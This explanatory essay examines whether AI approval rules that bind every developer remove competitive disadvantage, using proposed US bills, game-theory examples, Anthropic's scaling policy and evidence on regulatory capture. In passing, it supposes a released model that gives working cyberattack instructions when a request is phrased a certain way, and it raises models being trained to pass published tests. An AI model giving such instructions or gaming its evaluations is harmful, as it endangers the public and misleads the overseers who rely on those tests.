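# Do AI approval rules that bind every developer remove the competitive disadvantage?

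## What is an AI approval rule, and why might it put a developer at a disadvantage?

An AI approval rule requires a developer to get consent from one or more outside parties before training, using, releasing or changing an AI system. The outside party might be a government agency, a foreign regulator, or a private auditor working under a government licence. Governments have long applied similar rules to new medicines and passenger aircraft. AI approval rules are recent, and most are still proposals.

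A common objection to AI approval rules is that a developer who waits for approval falls behind one who doesn't. The usual reply is that a rule binding every developer puts none of them behind the others. Whether that reply is right depends on which developers the rule actually binds and what a developer loses by waiting.

### Where the rule can apply

A developer may need approval at four points in a system's life. The first is training, the long computing run in which a model acquires its abilities. The second is internal use, when staff use the finished model for their own code and experiments before any customer sees it. The third is release. The fourth is changing the system after release, whether by retraining it, repairing a safety filter, returning to an older version, or shutting it down.

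A *release gate* is an approval rule that applies only when a developer offers a model to the public or to customers. A clear example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would keep an advanced system out of interstate and foreign commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme.

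A *development gate* is an approval rule that applies earlier than a release gate, to training a model or using it inside the company. A developer waiting for approval under a release gate loses sales, but its engineers can still use the new model to build the next one. Under a development gate, the developer loses both the sales and that use of the model while it waits.

Approval rules are harder to apply to changes made after a system is approved. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Act is not an approval rule, but an approval rule that covered every change would, read literally, make a developer ask permission before using the kill switch, so a sensible drafter would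 exempt stopping a system. Repairs are harder to exempt because a patch that fixes one flaw can create another, so a reviewer has some reason to check it first.

### Why several approvers take longer than one

Suppose users discover that a released model gives working instructions for a cyberattack when they phrase the request a certain way. Engineers write a fix in a day, but the rule requires approval from a private auditor, a national testing agency, and a regulator in a second country where the company sells.

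If three approvers act one after another and each takes five working days, the fix is fifteen working days late. When all three start at once, the developer waits for the slowest. If each has an 80% chance of answering within a week and they work independently, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, compared with 80% for a single approver. Approvers who rely on the same tests will tend to be late together, which would put the chance between 51% and 80%. More approvers also make an objection more likely. If each independently has a 10% chance of sending the fix back, there is a 27% chance that at least one will, and the other two then have to review the rewritten fix after already approving the original.

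Approval is slow because all three approvers must sign. If any two were enough, the chance of an answer within the week would be about 90%, higher than with a single approver. But two approvers could then overrule the third, which is a poor arrangement if each watches for a different danger.

Even a single review of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has no natural end. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but still cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Reviews also require staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that an approval rule relying on CAISI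 binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. An agency with too few testers can either approve models with little scrutiny, which leaves the rule with little force, or make developers wait.

The actual approvers are also not always the ones listed on paper. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer waiting on the centre's testers might reasonably wonder whether it is also waiting for someone else's approval.

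### Relative disadvantage and the absolute cost of delay

Waiting for approval harms a developer and the public in two ways. *Relative disadvantage* is how far a developer falls behind its rivals because it waits and they do not. The *absolute cost of delay* is what people lose because of the wait, even if every rival waits equally long.

Suppose two developers, A and B, finish equally good models on the same day. If A waits 30 days for approval and B releases at once, A is 30 days behind. If both wait 30 days, neither is behind, but everybody who would have used either model gets it a month late. A's relative disadvantage grows with how much longer A waits than B, while the overall loss from delay depends on the length of the waits and remains even when they are equal.

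When a security fix needs three signatures, the delay can do more harm through attacks than through lost ground to competitors. If every company's model has the same vulnerability and every company needs the same signatures to fix it, no company gains on another, but attackers still have extra weeks to exploit it.

Delay also has benefits, because a review is meant to catch a dangerous model before it does damage. A legislator has to weigh those benefits against the absolute losses from waiting. Relative disadvantage affects whether a company can comply, or a country can legislate, without falling too far behind others that carry on. Making everyone wait addresses only the relative disadvantage. It doesn't answer the objection that a useful medical model will arrive a month late.

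### The complaint

A developer waiting for approval could argue that customers who want the best tool this month will buy it from a rival that already has it. Some of them will build their own software around the rival's tool and not come back. Developers pay for the next model's computing partly from sales of the current one, so losing a quarter's sales can lead to a weaker model the following year. Researchers who want to work with the most capable systems also have reason to leave a company that is falling behind, and they often hold shares in it that could lose value.

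*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for years that leading on AI gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to press for adequate safety policy. By that reasoning, a cautious company that falls behind loses not only customers but also its say over the rules.

The complaint is strongest when waiting is voluntary, because then only the careful developers wait. Their customers move to less careful rivals, and the public faces the same risks from models that no outsider has reviewed. The careful developers therefore lose business for very little gain in safety. Governments make a similar argument about countries. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hinder American competitiveness in AI, according to an article on the site of the Office of Rep. Ted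 Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

This account holds only if a rival has a comparable model ready, customers are willing to switch within weeks, and the wait is long compared with the developer's lead. A developer with a six-month lead that waits a month for approval loses a month of sales but is still ahead. The point about influence is also less certain than it looks. Hashim describes Anthropic's theory in order to criticise the company. He judges that a draft federal bill it circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 was much weaker than one already before Congress. If he is right, a leading company does not reliably use the influence it keeps by staying ahead to push for stricter rules.

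Still, people inside the industry have acted as if the problem were having to wait while competitors don't. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Senator Adam Schiff took a similar position that September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them at every company.

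### The rules in force and proposed in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan described it as a call for developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A developer that takes part therefore waits for a review that its competitors can skip, which is the disadvantage the complaint describes.

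In practice, the process has been less voluntary than the text suggests. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that same month. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

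On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Neither deadline requires a company to get an auditor's approval before a release.

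Three bills in Congress, none of which is law, would go further. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Their prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a December 3 news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the purest release gate of the three. It would create a licensing regime in which a developer must wait for approval before releasing an advanced model. Private, independent verification organisations would evaluate the models.

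The FRONTIER Act would not ordinarily require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July version would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with duties that increase with the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The top tier would include companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. An independent verification organisation would assess these developers continuously, but they would not need its approval to release a model. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the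 matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. One of each, back to back, would hold a model for about four and a half months unless the Secretary lifted the order sooner. Each order applies to one developer's model, so rivals may well carry on in the meantime. A law that covers every developer can therefore still put one of them at a disadvantage. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

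The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only one of the three with both a release gate and a development gate. Jacobs's office published the plan on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues explain that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release.

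CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to their development. Unlike a ban that ends once a regulator approves a model, these limits would not be lifted by an approval. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, or in about July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

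## Why would binding every developer remove the disadvantage?

The usual reply to the complaint has four premises:

1. An approval rule makes a developer wait before it can use or sell a new model.
2. Waiting loses a developer ground only to rivals that have a comparable model and wait less.
3. **The rule binds all of those rivals, and the regulator can make them comply.**
4. The rule makes all of them wait about equally long.

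Conclusion: the rule loses no developer any ground to its rivals.

The argument depends mostly on the premise in bold. It is close to true by definition that waiting hurts a developer only if a rival waits less, and a regulator can reduce unequal waits by hiring more reviewers. But a legislature can't make a rival comply just by writing "every developer" into a statute. The rival may be abroad, or a group of volunteers who have already published their model for anyone to download.

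### A worked example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a comparable model and share a market worth 100. If both wait for approval, or both skip it, they split the market evenly. If only one skips, it reaches customers first and takes 80. Each developer that skips also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected cost of 10 to itself and 10 to the other, because a disaster with one company's model can scare customers away from the whole industry.

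If both wait, each earns 50. If A skips and B waits, A earns 80 − 10 = 70 and B earns 20 − 10 = 10. If both skip, each has half the market but bears the cost of both developers' accidents, so each earns 50 − 20 = 30.

| | B waits | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A skips** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by skipping than by waiting. If B waits, A earns 70 rather than 50, and if B skips, A earns 30 rather than 10. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a label that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the leading AI companies in the summer of 2026.

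The developers won't keep a promise to wait here, because each gains 20 by breaking it. A common rule that fines them more than 20 for not waiting makes waiting each one's best choice, and each then earns 50. Both are better off with the rule, so a company can sincerely ask a government to restrict it. If the regulator can collect the fine from A but not from B, A waits alone and earns 10. A third developer outside the rule could also take customers from both.

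This result depends on the numbers. If customers are loyal and a lone skipper takes only 55 of the market, it earns 45, less than the 50 it would get by waiting, so it would wait even without a rule. If accidents hurt only the public and cost the developers nothing, each developer earns 50 whether both skip or both wait. The rule then protects the public but gives the developers no reason to ask for it.

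The example also leaves out the absolute cost of delay, because the market is worth 100 however long everyone waits. If a joint wait shrank it to 90, each developer would earn 45, still well above 30. The developers would do better with no rule only if the market shrank below 60.

### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the general version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they were at OpenAI. They described responsible development as a collective action problem in which most companies would prefer a safer industry, but competition gives each a reason to spend less time on safety than it would like. Customers don't correct this because they can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and because some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. One of their examples is Microsoft,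 which had already asked for facial recognition regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing its risks.

They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the example above. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they gain a lot if all cooperate (50 each), lose a lot if none do (down to 30), lose little by cooperating alone (here they lose a lot, falling from 50 to 10), and gain little by cheating (here 20). The fifth condition is trust. An enforced rule removes the gain from cheating, and a developer that knows its rival will comply doesn't have to trust it.

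The argument assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They also note that a front-runner with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. A common rule therefore helps developers most when they are close together, as American developers are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

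### When a common rule helps and when it hurts

The two-developer example has one level of danger and no benefit from getting a model sooner. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) varies both in a model where two developers race through many rounds of work towards a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

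When the race is short and the prize is large, the smaller sums earned along the way hardly matter, and the payoffs become simple. Take the prize divided by the number of rounds as the unit:

- Two careful developers earn ½ each.
- Two careless developers earn *s*(1 − *r*)/2 each. They finish sooner but may lose everything.
- A careless developer racing a careful one earns *s*(1 − *r*), and the careful one gets almost nothing.

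Carelessness is better for the pair when *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, or equivalently when *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, regardless of which is better for the pair. When half the field is careful and half is careless, a careless developer averages ¾ × *s*(1 − *r*) and a careful one averages ¼. So carelessness spreads whenever *r* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), a much higher threshold than 1 − 1/*s*.

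Between those two limits, developers race carelessly even though they would all earn more if all were careful. A common rule makes them better off only in that range.

| Speed of a careless developer | Rule lowers joint earnings | Rule raises joint earnings | Developers are careful anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | risk below 9% | 9% to 70% | above 70% |
| 1.5 | risk below 33% | 33% to 78% | above 78% |
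| 2 | risk below 50% | 50% to 83% | above 83% |

At speed 1.5 and a 50% risk, two careless developers earn 0.375 each, and a rule that made both careful would raise that to 0.5. If the risk is only 20%, they earn 0.6 each by being careless, and the same rule would cut that to 0.5. Han and colleagues base their main warning on such low-risk cases: punishing all risky conduct unconditionally can lower welfare, because developers lose more from all slowing down than they gain from avoiding accidents. A regulator would like to punish carelessness only where the risk is high enough, but it seldom knows the speed or the risk of a new technology in advance.

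Han and colleagues' alternative is a voluntary pledge with penalties. Before the race, each developer chooses whether to commit to precautions, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer pledges and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but its rival is then free to be careless too. They found that this approach doesn't discourage useful risk-taking where the danger is low, and that where the danger is in the middle range, it produces more safety than punishment without a pledge.

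Suppose a developer needs six months to build an AI model and one more to get it approved. Skipping approval makes the developer 7/6, or about 1.17, times as fast. By the formula, a rule that binds every developer benefits the developers themselves only if skipping approval carries more than about a 14% chance of losing everything. Few people would put the risk of an ordinary release that high.

But "welfare" in the model means only what the developers earn, and if there is a disaster, the careless developer loses its winnings and nobody else loses anything. Once the regulator also counts harm to the public, the bar falls, and it would fall far for an AI model that could help someone start an epidemic. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that companies would always gain from a common rule, but a weaker reason to doubt that the public would.

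### Who makes the argument, and on what conditions

Company leaders made versions of this argument before 2026. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval of frontier models might work, the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported approval regulation. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to get approval for their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law's main effect on competition is that none of them can now gain an edge by stopping.

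Anthropic stated the problem most clearly on February 24, 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it had used since 2023 to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models, alone if necessary, whenever it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. The new version dropped this. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current text dates from July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

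The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include making strong arguments that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks the best way to achieve this is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough, which would be very close to an approval rule.

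An appendix sets out when Anthropic would hold back because of where its competitors stand. The conditions apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
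- **Its rivals are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that same strong argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If only one competitor has a better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so but not necessarily a delay. It also makes no promise to delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation in the prisoner's dilemma, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

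Over the summer, the argument moved from company policy to requests for government action. On June 4, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Six days later, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

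"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement, followed on July 28. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. They asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown but did not agree to one. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

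*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sorted its proposed steps by how many others would have to join in. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work regardless of what anyone else did. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need the other companies in democratic countries, and the third would need authoritarian governments as well. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

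He also warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. An approval rule avoids this problem because the companies obey a statute and don't have to make a deal with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

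### Whether the condition is an excuse

A company with no intention of waiting could also say that it would wait if everyone else had to. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that other companies would use the change "as an excuse" to weaken their own commitments. They point out that the old policy was conditional too. It started with strong safeguards, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors weren't matching them. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

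Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and argue that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it does. Support for regulation seems a fair test of any company that cites this problem. If the company doesn't wait only because its rivals won't, it should welcome a law that makes them wait.

The companies' record on that test is mixed. Anthropic backed SB 53, but critics thought the federal bill it drafted in October 2026 was weak. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy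 for publicly reporting serious incidents, but that doesn't explain why it opposed the audits.

Critics can also question whether waiting alone is as useless as the companies suggest. In the two-developer example, A loses heavily by waiting while B skips review, but the accident cost to each developer still falls from 20 to 10. Anthropic's reasoning is stronger if accidents depend on how many people use unreviewed models. If B's unreviewed model then serves 80% of the market, the cost falls only from 20 to 16.

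Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence the industry by example, though less powerfully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt that racing for first place is a good tradeoff.

The fullest answer from the companies' side is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), in which Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives his own views. He argues that such policies were never meant to get responsible companies to slow down when others won't, and he doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised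 trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused because of evidence like that would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to warn others of the danger, but he doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance.

Karnofsky also writes that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he finds it implausible that the rest of the field would slow down too. This fits poorly with the official explanation for the policy he led. If he is right, voluntary pledges of the kind Han and colleagues favour will achieve little because some developers will decline to make them. A law could still bind those developers if they were within its jurisdiction.

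Anthropic waited alone in November, when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. For a law that would also bind its rivals, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. So the company is willing to wait roughly four to six times as long if everyone else must. The difference is consistent with a real fear of falling behind, but also with the company finding long waits easier to propose than to adopt.

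Investors didn't seem to share the fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, so investors may have been reacting to the company's reputation as much as to its schedule. One morning's trading is weak evidence about how many customers would leave during a six-week wait.

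## Does a rule that binds everyone cost everyone the same?

Developers A and B in the earlier example are identical, so a common rule burdens them equally. Real developers differ in how much money they have, when they finish their models and how well they get on with the government. The same rule can therefore move some ahead of others, even if they all obey it.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Much of the cost of getting approval doesn't depend on how much a company sells. Every developer has to document the model, keep it secure while outsiders test it, and answer reviewers' questions. If that costs $20 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. Both wait equally long for approval, but the smaller one may decide not to build the model.

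These costs rise when several governments write their own rules. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported in July. But Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three leading bills in December would override stronger state laws.

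Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that licensing could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. They cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to the US market. That figure is a poor measure of what approval costs because it includes the research itself, much of which a company would need to do anyway.

Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* offers more direct evidence, from cases where the United States loosened its rules for medical devices. Using regulatory records, patents and insurance claims, Rogers found that deregulation led to more and better new devices, without an increase in severe adverse events. The gains came especially from smaller and less experienced firms, so the stricter rules had probably hurt small firms most.

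Customers can make the imbalance worse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators could enforce from May 25, 2018, covered any company, large or small, that handled EU residents' personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the law's effect on vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

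Within a week, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites tended to keep the big ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with a standard index that adds up the squares of the vendors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%.

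By the end of the year, overall concentration was back where it started, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The recovery is hard to interpret because the law also changed how foreign websites behaved, which left no clean control group. Websites may also have become less careful about complying, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The initial jump is better established. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased.

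The big vendors gained under the GDPR because nervous customers stayed with them, not because they got through a review faster. Although the GDPR is not an approval rule, a bank choosing an AI supplier might think the same way and pick the company least likely to lose its approval.

### The queue for reviewers

Three developers submit comparable models on the same day to an agency with one testing team, which needs 30 days of work per model. How far apart they end up depends on how the agency organises the work:

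| Arrangement | First developer waits | Second waits | Third waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, one model at a time | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| One team, time split equally | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Three teams | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

Testing one model at a time puts the third developer 60 days behind the first, which is a lot when leads last only a few months. Splitting the team's time among all three removes the relative disadvantage, but every developer then waits as long as the third would have. Hiring two more teams solves both problems, if the agency can find the people.

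A first-come, first-served queue also gives developers a reason to rush. A company could submit a half-finished model to hold its place, or skimp on its own safety tests to get in a week earlier. A large developer with four models to submit could occupy the only team for 120 days. The agency could prevent some of this by limiting each company to one model at a time and drawing lots among those that apply in the same month.

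The queue may well get longer. Guha and colleagues expect the number of AI systems meeting the criteria for a licence to grow, because methods keep getting cheaper and developers can build on published designs. Frequent licence renewals would lengthen the queue further.

### Going first with a new kind of product

Being first in the queue helps, but a company that introduces a new kind of product can face a longer review than the companies that follow it. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used US medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new category with the next company's device in that category. The first devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review, which implies roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second company's.

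The delay used up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern also found that financially constrained firms made up a 25 to 52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), describes this as consistent with pioneering being more expensive for such firms. This finding doesn't prove that approval deterred them from pioneering, since they have other reasons to let another firm go first.

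If AI reviews followed the same pattern, a review that normally takes 60 days would take about 80 for the first model with a new ability. A pioneer that submitted 30 days before its rival would get approval on day 80 and the rival on day 90, so its lead would shrink to 10 days. With a head start of only 15 days, the pioneer would get approval five days after the company that copied it.

Earlier studies of drugs found an advantage for early movers, so the pattern isn't universal. Stern's explanation suggests that AI models would be more like devices. The delay arose because the regulator didn't know how to judge the evidence and the companies didn't know what evidence to collect. It had little to do with how novel the technology was. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on nine types of device, later approvals took about 40% less time, a saving of 6.1 months.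 An AI agency could likewise publish its tests and pass marks before the first application arrives, but developers could then train their models to pass those particular tests.

### Discretion and capture

An approver can also favour one company without breaking any rule. If the law allows 60 days for a review, an official could approve one developer's model on day 20 and take all 60 days to approve a rival's equally safe one. Both reviews meet the deadline, but the rival waits 40 days longer. This favouritism is hard to prove because asking the rival extra questions looks like diligence.

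A company that fears such treatment has reason to please the approver in ways unrelated to safety, such as keeping quiet about other government policies. The US government's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 makes this worry plausible. Fixed deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal would help, but a developer with a two-month lead would gain little from an appeal that takes two months.

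Officials can also end up favouring established companies as a group. This is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Guha and colleagues cite research linking doctors' lobbying to a higher chance that a state will require licences for healthcare occupations.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argued against AI licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He was responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable AI. Wheeler had overseen more than three million radio-frequency licences. He wrote that they had gradually shifted from protecting the public to protecting the businesses that held them, and he expected AI licences to enrich incumbents too.

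A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule also keeps out a competitor. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. For example, an incumbent with $10 billion in revenue might pay $20 million for approval. If the same bill keeps out a newcomer that would have taken 1% of the incumbent's sales, the rule saves the incumbent $100 million in revenue.

Radio is an imperfect comparison, however. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a radio licence has to shut others out, while a government can approve any number of AI models. OpenAI's resistance to mandatory state audits is also odd for a company trying to burden its rivals, unless it expected to bear most of the burden itself. The arithmetic shows only that incumbents could want licensing for bad reasons, and a rule proposed for selfish reasons might still make the public safer.

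### What size thresholds leave unbound

Proposals usually address worries about small firms by exempting them. Altman's proposal covered only efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", and the FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size. If a rule applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a $20 million approval cost would be less than 4% of any covered developer's revenue, and a newcomer below that threshold would pay nothing.

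But if some developers are exempt, those bound by the rule still have a domestic competitor that isn't. This matters little if small developers can't build comparable models, which is the assumption behind thresholds based on training computation. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations is expensive, so a rule with that threshold would bind only the rich companies with the most capable models.

That assumption now looks doubtful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov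 pointed out that "most" still allows for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, to have used more. A 10²⁶ threshold might therefore bind a company's best model but not its second-best, or a rival's model that matches the second-best.

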